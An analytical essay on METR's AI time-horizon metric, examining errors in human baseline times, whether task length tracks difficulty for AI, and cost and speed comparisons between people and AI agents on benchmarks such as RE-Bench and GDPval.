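Take first an error that is the same proportion on every task. Let t be the recorded time and suppose that the true time is c × t. METR's curve uses the difference between the logarithms of the horizon and the task's time, and multiplying both by c leaves this difference unchanged:

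log(c × h) − log(c × t) = log h − log t

A horizon of c × h therefore fits the AI system's successes and failures exactly as well as h did before. Every system's horizon is multiplied by c, which adds log c to every point on METR's chart. The trend line shifts up or down, but its slope and the doubling time stay the same.

An error that scales all horizons equally affects forecasts much less than a change in their growth rate, as Kwa and colleagues illustrate. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, an AI system needs about eight doublings to reach a month of work, or 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, that takes 4.8 years. If the true horizons are all half as long, one more doubling is needed, which adds 0.6 years. If the true doubling time is twice as long, reaching a month of work takes an extra 4.8 years.

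The growth rate changes when the error depends on the length of the task. A simple way to describe this is

true time = a × t^k

If k is above 1, the recorded times are increasingly too short as tasks get longer. Taking logarithms gives log(true time) = log a + k log t, so a system with a recorded horizon of h has a true horizon of a × h^k. Whenever the recorded horizon doubles, the true one grows by a factor of 2^k. It therefore goes through k doublings in the time METR records as one:

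true doubling time = recorded doubling time ÷ k

With k = 1.2, a doubling time of seven months becomes 7 ÷ 1.2, or about 5.8 months. The constant a does not affect the doubling time.

The same correction makes the success curve flatter, because its steepness is also divided by k. In the earlier example, where the steepness is 0.85, the 50% horizon is 5.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. With k = 1.2, that ratio would be 5.1^1.2, or about seven. AI systems would then be improving faster than METR reports, but they would also be less reliable on tasks well below their 50% horizon.

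The size of k depends on the range of task lengths over which the error builds up. In every row of this table, METR has understated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest.

| Range of recorded times | k | A doubling time of seven months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 1.08 | 6.5 months |
| 10 minutes to 8 hours | 1.18 | 5.9 months |
| 1 hour to 8 hours | 1.33 | 5.25 months |

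The first row is essentially Kwa's argument in a January 2026 note for METR. Because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, Kwa concludes that even errors that depend on task length would not change the doubling time much. This is right for the trend since 2019. But Kwa also relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR systematically misjudges those tasks, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. Recent systems are all in the upper part of the range, so they are closer to the table's last row than to its first.

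A large or very small k can occur in practice. The SWE-bench Verified labels gave a doubling time of 70 days, compared with 143 days for METR's own tasks, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5.

### METR's checks

Kwa and colleagues tested how uncertainty in the human times affects their forecast for when AI will have a one-month horizon. They recalculated the forecast 10,000 times, each time multiplying every task's time by its own random factor, based on how widely the baseliners' times varied. In a later note for METR, Kwa describes the effect on the results as minimal.

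This agrees with the calculation for 20 tasks and is good evidence that having only a few attempts per task doesn't spoil the long-run trend. But the test gave each task an independent random factor, so it covers only errors that cancel out across tasks, not errors that all the tasks share or that grow with task length.

A second group of checks comes closer to testing how differences between workers affect the results. Kwa and colleagues recalculated their results using only baseliners whose abilities they felt very confident in. They also limited the data to tasks with at least two baselines and used only the fastest time on each, then only the slowest. They call their results "largely robust" across all their checks but give no figures for these, which they ran on a slightly earlier version of the data.

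The spread of 2.3 gives a rough estimate of the missing figures. The fastest of four people typically takes about 42% of the median time, and the slowest about 2.4 times the median. If every task had four successful baselines, using the fastest times would cut all the horizons by more than half and using the slowest would more than double them, so only the growth rate can be called "robust".

Even the growth rate would change a little if long tasks have fewer successful baselines than short ones, because the fastest of two people is less extreme than the fastest of four. Suppose ten-minute tasks have four successful baselines each and eight-hour tasks have two. At the extremes, a doubling time of seven months would become 6.4 months using only the fastest times and 7.8 months using only the slowest.

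Kwa's January note puts the effect of different timing conventions on horizons at more than 1.25 times. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25% by itself, which happens to be a useful test of the log-normal model. For log-normal times, the expected ratio between the two averages is

e^(s²(1 − 1/n)/2)

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms and n is the number of attempts. Barry's value for s is 0.78, and with four attempts the formula gives 1.26, almost exactly what METR found.

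A factor of 1.25 is best read as a minimum. Choosing faster people could matter more than choosing a different average. Timing people who are all one standard deviation faster than those baseliners would divide every horizon by 2.3. The individual horizon estimates are imprecise anyway. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20, and Kwa admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

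### Noise on the longest tasks

Independent errors cancel less well at the top of the scale. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that all really take four hours, and one person is timed on each. With Barry's estimate of the spread, about two of the ten will be recorded at eight hours or more. If the suite has no real eight-hour tasks, these two will be treated as its eight-hour tasks. An AI system that succeeds at half of all four-hour tasks will succeed at about half of these, so it will seem to have an eight-hour horizon.

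In the middle of the scale, tasks whose recorded times are too high are balanced by longer tasks whose recorded times are too low. At the top, there are few longer tasks to offset the times that are too high, so Barry expects METR's 50% horizons for the best AI systems to be too high.

Barry measured the effect in two ways. The simpler was to lower every task time above eight hours to exactly eight. This reduced the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. The long horizons therefore don't come only from a few tasks with very long estimates.

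For the other method, SIMEX (short for simulate and extrapolate), Barry added random errors to the human times and refitted the horizons, 200 times at each of several noise levels. The results show how much the horizon rises as the noise increases. Barry then extended this trend backwards, past the noise level of the real data, to estimate the horizon with no noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjustment reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes. Errors in the times flatten the success curve, which pushes the 50% and 80% horizons apart, so adjusting for them also raised the 80% horizon slightly. Barry then repeated the exercise with other statistical models. One of them, which gives every AI system's success curve the same steepness, gave a 50% horizon of about eight hours and 20 minutes before the adjustment and seven hours and 51 minutes after it. The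 adjusted results from the four methods that gave a 50% figure on the full suite were all between six hours and 49 minutes and seven hours and 51 minutes.

That agreement makes seven or eight hours more believable than 12, but the adjustment is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Extrapolating from such scattered data could easily give the wrong answer, and Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers.

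The adjustment made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5, so noise in the human times mainly exaggerates recent growth. Reducing a horizon by 36% removes about 0.64 doublings. At seven months per doubling, METR's chart would show Opus 4.6 about four and a half months too far along the trend. Someone who compared it only with systems from the year before would see an acceleration partly caused by timing errors.

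### ErnestScribbler's reanalysis

The most thorough test of the human times comes from outside METR. In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for three weaknesses in the times: most tasks have few attempts, some have only an estimate, and METR leaves out failed attempts. The reanalysis then worked out how these weaknesses affect the horizons and the doubling time.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's estimate of about seven months would stay between 6.3 and 7.7 months. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 207 days with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, which is about 20% below to 16% above the estimate. These problems with the human times therefore affect the growth rate less than the uncertainty METR already reports.

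The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%. If the widths are measured in logarithms, that would turn an interval of a factor of two either way into one of about 2.2. A shared error as large as the spread between people had a much bigger effect. It moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which follows from the first derivation with c equal to 2.3.

Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would mean a horizon between 6 hours 11 minutes and 7 hours 6 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, the increase puts AI systems two and a half to four months further along the trend. The failures must have been genuine for the increase to show what METR's times are missing.

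Dividing the human times by the baseliners' success rates suggested a much larger effect on growth, cutting the doubling time from seven months to just over five. ErnestScribbler's smaller effect is probably more accurate. The division assumes that failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, but METR's pay scheme encouraged people to quit early. Even if the 28% applied to the weakest AI systems and the 47% to the strongest, the difference would add only 0.2 doublings to the whole trend.

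The failures and the noise also bias the best systems' horizons in opposite directions. Barry roughly estimates that removing the noise would lower them by 30%. Correcting for the failures would then raise the result by 28% to 47%, bringing it to between 90% and 103% of METR's published figure. This doesn't show that METR's figures are accurate to within 10%, because the two corrections might interact and the noise correction is little better than a guess. But correcting for only one of the two could make the horizons less accurate.

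For a single system's horizon, the choice of tasks matters more than the small number of attempts on each. Barry considers task choice the main source of uncertainty in METR's results, often shifting them by a factor of two in either direction. When it released Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) acknowledged that the trend is "somewhat sensitive" to which tasks are included. Even a stable doubling time doesn't settle how progress will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of AI progress to the newer data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

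### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler could not test whether harder tasks were timed with stronger baseliners, a bias that could change the doubling time. Suppose the people timed on eight-hour tasks are 2.3 times as fast as those timed on ten-minute tasks, which is the usual spread. The ten-minute times are then right for an ordinary baseliner, but that person would need more than 18 hours for a task listed at eight. The formula for k then gives about 1.2, so a doubling time of seven months would really be about 5.8 months.

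METR had good reason to give long tasks to people who were likely to finish them, because a failed eight-hour attempt costs up to $800 at the advertised hourly rate and produces no usable time. The same bias can arise even if tasks are assigned at random. If only half of the people given a hard task finished it, they would mostly be the stronger half, and METR would use only their times.

The bias could also run the other way. Long tasks tend to need rarer skills, so METR may have had to give more of them to people without the right expertise. That would make long tasks seem longer than they are and progress seem faster than it is. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

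A short completion time can mean a fast worker or a short task. Telling which requires knowing which baseliner produced each time, and the same people must have attempted tasks of different lengths. Suppose Ann finishes task A in 30 minutes and Ben takes an hour. Ann then finishes task B in five hours, and Ben never tries it. METR's method uses the geometric mean of the times, so it lists A at 42 minutes and B at five hours, about seven times as long. But judging by task A, Ann is twice as fast as Ben, so he would need about ten hours for B. Including his estimated time raises the mean for B to about seven hours, ten times as long as A.

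One shared task is far too little evidence, since Ben may just have had a bad hour. With enough overlapping attempts, a statistical model can estimate each task's length and each person's speed at the same time. METR's 140 baseliners made about four attempts each on HCAST, which might be enough. If the people on the longest tasks rarely did short ones, METR could pay ten of them to do a few one-hour tasks that others have already finished. At its advertised rate, that would cost about $1,000 per task before bonuses if each person took an hour.

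## Is a task that takes people longer also harder for a machine?

Even perfect human times would reveal little about AI unless tasks that take people longer were also harder for machines. METR's formula assumes a strict version of this relationship. It treats two tasks with the same human time as equally hard for AI and lowers a system's odds of success by the same factor each time the human time doubles.

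### How well human time predicts AI success

Kwa and colleagues compared each task's average success rate across all the models in their study with the logarithm of the task's human time. The average fell by about seven percentage points with each doubling of human time, and a straight line accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.83).

Averaging across models makes the fit look better because it smooths out luck and the particular strengths of individual models. The line therefore predicts how a mixture of models from several years will do on a task, which is easier than predicting how one of them will do.

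The wide range of task lengths also raises R². In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique from December 2025, a commenter repeated the calculation without the SWAA tasks, which all take less than a minute. R² fell to 0.51, but the slope hardly changed, going from 7.2 to 7.6 points per doubling. One of the METR paper's authors replied that R² naturally falls when the range narrows. If every task took 47 minutes, human time couldn't explain any of the differences between them.

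The steady slope is good evidence that longer tasks are harder for AI above one minute too. But 0.51 is the more useful figure for ordinary work, since few jobs take only seconds. If the remaining tasks were spread evenly between one minute and 16 hours on a logarithmic scale, the typical error would be about 21 percentage points, the same as the effect of a sevenfold difference in human time.

Most of this error is systematic. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted a METR task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If human time alone determined the chance of success, the expected figure would be about 60%. Tasks that are surprisingly hard for one AI system also tend to be surprisingly hard for others. After allowing for task length, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between the success rates of different models.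 Some tasks must therefore be hard for machines in general for reasons that human time doesn't reflect.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the latest of them Claude Mythos, and used Item Response Theory, as BRIDGE does, to estimate each system's ability and each task's difficulty for AI. Their model also estimates how difficulty depends on the human time t:

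difficulty = f(log₂ t) + deviation

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but in this case never falls. The deviation lets a task, or a family of similar tasks, be harder or easier than others of the same length. METR's formula is close to the special case in which f is a straight line and there are no deviations.

The fitted curve was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so on average a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one.

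This changes the meaning of a tenfold gain. A system's 50% horizon is the human time at which difficulty matches its ability, so where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose difficulty rises by a tenth of a point per doubling of human time from 3 to 30 minutes, where the curve is flat, and by one point per doubling from 30 minutes to five hours, where it is steep. Both jumps are tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, but the first needs an improvement of only 0.33 points and the second needs 3.3. These numbers are invented, but Nguyen and Fithian also conclude from the real curve that the first jump is much easier than the second.

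To check that the bend wasn't an accident of the data, they repeatedly fitted the model to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line gave nearly the same predictions, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt estimated horizons of several hours.

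It also affects METR's chart less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian converted their ability scores into minutes with a simple rescaling, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which follow the curve, matched less well, so METR's straight line seems to have measured ability. The chart therefore shows fairly well how much each system improved on the last, but between 2 and 30 minutes its labels are a poor guide to which tasks a system completes half the time.

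Nobody knows whether difficulty for AI also levels off among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data end at 30 hours, and they see no reason why the line relating human time to difficulty should stay straight beyond that. If week-long tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a minor improvement could raise the best horizon from a day to a week. If they are much harder, horizons could stall while AI keeps getting better.

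### Long but easy, short but hard

A pocket calculator can fail at a multiplication that takes a person less time than one it gets right. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that long multiplication takes a person time in proportion to the product of the two numbers' lengths, while a calculator fails only when the answer doesn't fit. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit multiplications, and the answer always fits on a ten-digit calculator. Multiplying a two-digit number by a ten-digit one takes only 20, but the answer has at least 11 digits, so the calculator fails.

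*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives examples of tasks whose length for people doesn't match their difficulty for AI systems. Rote mathematics can take a person extremely long and an AI system almost no time, while people quickly solved some simple puzzles about spatial reasoning or everyday physics that the AI systems of the time could not. Tedious work takes people longer without being much harder for a machine that doesn't get bored or lose its place. A puzzle that depends on one insight may take a person five minutes, yet a machine may fail to solve it however long it works.

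Recall has a similar effect, because people often have to look up things that a language model has memorised. If a person takes 40 minutes on a task and spends 30 of them reading the manual, the listed time is four times as long as the part that would be hard for a model that has memorised the manual.

The models that Kwa and colleagues studied sometimes failed to use this advantage. In one task, the instructions mentioned a document that explained how to use a piece of software. The models typically guessed the commands and opened the document only after getting an error. They also struggled when they couldn't check whether an answer was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved working out a hidden mathematical function when each test of it had a cost.

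### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure such features directly. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder than a benchmark, such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the person is working, unstated scoring rules, and no way to check the answer. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task.

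Each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. On METR's tasks, doubling the human completion time lowered it by about the same amount.

The average task had only 3.2 of the 16 factors, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. A horizon measured on METR's tasks therefore probably overstates what AI can do with a research paper that takes a person equally long, though nobody can tell by how much from tasks that all have fewer of the factors.

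The eight-point effect calls for caution for two reasons. The team chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for AI after seeing what the models of the day struggled with, so the effect may be smaller for later models. Messy tasks also tended to be long, which makes it harder to separate the effect of messiness from that of length. However, messiness didn't seem to slow progress. Among tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

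One small experiment shows how unpredictable these effects are. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of research papers and made it messier by replacing the file and folder names with meaningless ones. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a β of 0.85, the horizon formula predicts a drop from 60% to 44%.

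The difference came from a trivial mismatch in names. The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact words in the question, found nothing, and guessed. In the messier version, o1 was told only to look through the folder, so it searched more broadly. This is a single task, but making it messier more than doubled the time people needed and made it easier for o1.

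### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks nearly all involve software. In July 2025, METR looked at how strongly the time a task takes people predicts models' success on other benchmarks. On METR's own tasks, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR considered a time horizon meaningless if this factor was below 1.28 for most models.

The relationship was even stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it was clear for weaker models but faded as models got most of the questions right. For the best models, questions that take people longer were hardly more difficult than the rest.

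The link between task length and difficulty was weakest for questions about videos, where METR used the length of the video because it had no human times. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean the model can do 17 hours of work, because a question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip, and a person can skip to the relevant scene. Price was no better as a substitute for time, since o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer.

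Horizons also grew at different rates, doubling about every three months on competition mathematics but only every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. A doubling time measured on software tasks therefore can't be applied to other work.

The largest comparison outside software is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They used a US government list of what people do in their jobs to write about 12,000 short, realistic tasks of the kind a manager might give a worker. Forty-one language models released between 2023 and 2025 answered them. People with experience of the job then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without changes, and estimated how long the task would take a person.

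Managers would have accepted 60% of the answers, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.27. The same calculation on METR's data gave a drop of 1.08, four times as much. The table applies both slopes to a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Tasks | Drop in log-odds per tenfold increase in time | Success on 10-hour tasks | Success on 100-hour tasks |
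|---|---|---|---|
| METR's | 1.08 | 34% | 15% |
| All jobs in the worker survey | 0.27 | 53% | 47% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 0.29 | 53% | 46% |
| Office and administrative jobs | 0.14 | 57% | 53% |

Mertens and colleagues found no clear relationship between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it in about half of the job groups, including legal work and most healthcare.

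They think the main reason for the difference is that METR's tasks have definite right answers while much other work doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because the slope was almost as flat for computing jobs. The survey's format probably matters more. Each example contained all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, with no files to open or software to run. A job that takes a person a week becomes a short written answer, and a reader can overlook a mistake that an automatic test would catch.

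The human times were also the workers' own estimates, which most of them gave after reading the AI's answers. Random errors in the times make a slope look flatter, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. METR's advance estimates were typically off by a factor of about two, so poor estimates are unlikely to be the main cause.

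A time horizon is nearly useless when the slope is as flat as 0.27, because the 50% horizon is then more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon. Raising a model's success rate from 60% to 66% at every task length would multiply its horizon by ten, whereas on METR's slope the same improvement would multiply it by 1.8. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, but for this reason they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

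### Does length itself cause failure?

Long tasks could be harder for AI simply because there is more to get wrong. Ord proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its 50% horizon h is then its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, which explains why a system that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. This rule also predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly one half. METR had measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The predicted 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

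Such a constant rate can arise when a task consists of many steps and the system must get every one right. This explanation fits poorly with work in which mistakes can be repaired, and AI systems have become better at repairing them. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 runs they examined to repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with two of 32 for o1.

Tests with adjustable lengths support Ord's formula up to a point. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curves for how success declines with length, using more than 10,000 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a curve in which each additional step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The rate of decline, and therefore the half-life, depended on the type of task almost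 as much as on the model.

That variety makes METR's curves hard to interpret. Suppose an AI system has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, and a suite has equal numbers of each at each length. The system succeeds on 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. On two-hour tasks it succeeds 36% of the time, more than the 20% (0.45²) expected if one constant failure rate applied to all tasks, because the easy tasks keep the average up. The system therefore seems to become more reliable the longer it works, although its failure rate on each kind of task is constant.

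Ord had warned of this in a footnote. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), he nevertheless concluded in February 2026 that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, after other analyses had found curves that flatten in this way. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as is usual on METR's tasks, the same curve could come from a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Which of these is true depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and the curve doesn't show that.

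To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to put the same steps into a short task and a long one. Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous answer by the next number on one list, then adds the next number on another. A 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version, but in 573 of 800 on the long one. Both results cover the same 24 steps, so the drop can't come from having more steps to get wrong, and something about being in a longer task must have made those steps harder.

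Qwen3-8B lost accuracy mostly because the lists in the instructions were longer. Lengthening them lowered its accuracy by 11.5 percentage points even when it still had to give only 24 answers, while asking for more answers had little effect in that experiment. Both changes lowered accuracy for a second model, gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long task as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

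Length can therefore cause failure in two ways, by adding steps that might go wrong and by making each step harder. The experiment used two small models and artificial arithmetic, so it doesn't show how much either matters in a day of programming. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data can't settle that either. It found signs of a rising failure rate in nine of the ten best systems on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, but in none of them when it used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The signs found in the full suite could also mean that longer tasks are harder from the start.

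### Measuring ability without human time

Evaluators could avoid these problems by leaving human time out. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Nguyen and Fithian call a major alternative to time horizons, uses only AI results to estimate how capable AI systems are and how difficult benchmarks are. It can combine many benchmarks, including those on which nobody has timed a person, and errors in human times can't affect it.

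A difficulty scale that doesn't use human completion times has no unit. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%. When these scores are converted into time horizons, Opus 4.5's is about twice as long as GPT-5's and nearly three times as long as o3's. The claim that AI is improving exponentially comes from this conversion into hours. Without hours, nobody can say that an ability has doubled, and stretching the scale differently would make steady progress look like accelerating progress, or the reverse.

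Kwa and colleagues point out that when task difficulty is estimated from AI results, adding a new system can change the scores of old ones. METR's original method avoids this because it calculates each system's horizon from that system's results alone. A scale based on AI results also can't include people unless they take the same tests.

Evaluators can use Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores to track progress, and can plot difficulty against human time to see whether hours are a sensible unit for the tasks at hand. For METR's software tasks, hours are mostly a sensible unit outside the flat stretch of the plot. Where the plot has almost no slope, as for video questions or the written answers in the worker survey, a plain success rate is more informative than a time horizon.

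## What happens when human and machine time are compared directly?

Human times can also show how much faster or cheaper an AI system is than a person, but an hour of human work and an hour of machine time are different resources.

A company can run 16 copies of an AI system side by side and get eight hours of machine work in 30 minutes, which it can't do with one engineer. If a run goes wrong, starting another takes only more computing power. The system can also run around the clock, so a five-day limit gives it 120 working hours, compared with 40 for someone who works eight hours a day. But a person learns a lot in those 40 hours, whereas nothing learned in one separate run carries over to the others, and all the runs may make the same mistake.

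Extra copies of an AI system don't help with work that the system can't do at all. Tadepalli points out that in the standard economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so treats the range of tasks that AI can do separately from how much work it does per unit of computing power.

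### Equal hours in RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, gave experts and AI agents the same number of hours on each of its seven research engineering tasks. The starting code scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1. Experts and agents could split their hours into several attempts and keep the best result. With 32 hours, people had four eight-hour attempts, while an AI agent could make 64 half-hour ones.

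With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

The AI agents' fourfold lead at two hours is partly due to where the scale starts. Someone new to a task may spend most of that time reading the code and still score near zero, so even a modest improvement by an agent gives a score several times as high. The experts' lead at 32 hours is harder to dismiss, because the agents had made many attempts by then.

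In a note on what it calls the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks all the apples on the low branches but can't reach any others, while a person works more slowly but can climb. This also explains why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain.

The note replaces hours with dollars, which can cover wages, computing power and the cost of experiments. A companion survey of ways to measure agents' ability, also by METR (2026), calls money the more natural scale for comparing people and agents on one axis. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets, while people are better value at larger ones.

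METR compared human and AI work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors said in interviews that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six AI agents, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Even after more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. By the contributors' estimate, $3,000 of human work makes training only a little over 1% faster.

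In July 2026, the pattern from RE-Bench still held on a problem that people had already optimised heavily. The dollar figures are rough, because the human figures come largely from two people's recollections and METR thinks its setup wasted computing power on unnecessary experiments. Converting $3,000 into 20 hours of an engineer's time would also be misleading, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending.

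Newer models have improved on this kind of work. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a version of the speedrun with a limited budget.

### GDPval's speed and cost ratios

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, compares AI models with professionals on 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. Each task is based on something a professional had produced. The professionals, who had 14 years of experience on average, reported how long each task had taken them in real life. Several reviewers from the same occupation then checked these times and corrected errors.

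On the 220 tasks compared, experts took an average of 404 minutes, which comes to $361 at the median wage for each occupation. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents, so it was 90 times as fast at 1/474 of the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues call these ratios naive because they are calculated as if every GPT-5 result were usable.

They also considered a professional who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

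expected time = machine time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is the model's win rate, or how often graders preferred its work to the professional's. The grading software recorded an average checking time of 109 minutes. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model.

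| Model | Win rate | Naive speed ratio | Speed ratio after checking and redoing | Naive cost ratio | Cost ratio after checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 474 | 1.18 |

The naive ratios rank the four models in exactly the wrong order. They put GPT-4o first because it is quick and cheap, even though someone who relied on it would lose time.

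By this formula, using a model saves time only if its win rate is higher than the review time (plus a little machine time) divided by the human time, which is about 28% here. Even a perfect, instant model would make the professional only 3.7 times as fast, because checking its work would still take 109 minutes.

GPT-5's ratio of 1.12 is sensitive to the human times used to calculate it. Those times are estimates from memory, so they may be inaccurate, and the paper gives two different averages for the same 220 tasks. The speed analysis uses 404 minutes, but the summary statistics list 9.49 hours (about 569 minutes), possibly because they also include the reviewers' estimates. With the longer time, the ratio would be 1.24.

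Averages also hide the fact that the models' win rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose GPT-5 wins 50% of the time on two-hour tasks but 28% of the time on tasks of eleven and a half hours, with equal numbers of each. The average time and win rate are the same as before, but experts now have to redo a larger share of the long tasks than of the short ones, so the ratio drops to 1.03.

But redoing everything that loses to a veteran's work sets a very high standard. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good, and they rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, using GPT-5 would roughly double the speed of the work. The graders' 109 minutes may also be more than a manager would need to check one piece of work, because the graders were comparing two or more.

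The formula also omits the harm from accepting a disastrous result. Around 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and one of these could cancel out the savings from many successful tasks.

### The cost of an accepted result

Kwa and colleagues found that most successful AI runs on METR's tasks cost less than 10% of what a person would be paid for the same work. Like GDPval's naive ratios, this comparison leaves out failed runs and the work of checking the output.

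Suppose a contractor charges $100 for a task that takes an hour. An AI run costs $5 and succeeds half the time. Checking each result takes another contractor eight minutes, as in METR's experiment on its own code, and adds about $13. If the AI fails, the first contractor does the task, which adds $50 on average. The total is about $68 per accepted result, a saving of 32%. The saving would be 95% if the run were the only cost. Making the run free would reduce the total only to about $63.

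Since the run is cheap, it seems better to retry it before paying a person. Whether a retry works depends on why the first attempt failed.

| Approach | Every attempt has a 50% chance | AI always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others |
|---|---|---|
| A person does every task | $100 | $100 |
| One AI attempt, then a person | $68 | $68 |
| Two AI attempts, then a person | $53 | $78 |
| Four AI attempts, then a person | $41 | $96 |

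Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system usually either succeeds every time or fails every time on a given METR task, so real tasks are closer to the last column. GDPval's calculation for unlimited retries, which raises GPT-5's speed ratio from 1.12 to 1.39, treats every retry as having the same average chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that this calculation underestimates the model, because a professional would improve the instructions after each failure. Better instructions would help with misunderstandings, but not with tasks the model can't do.

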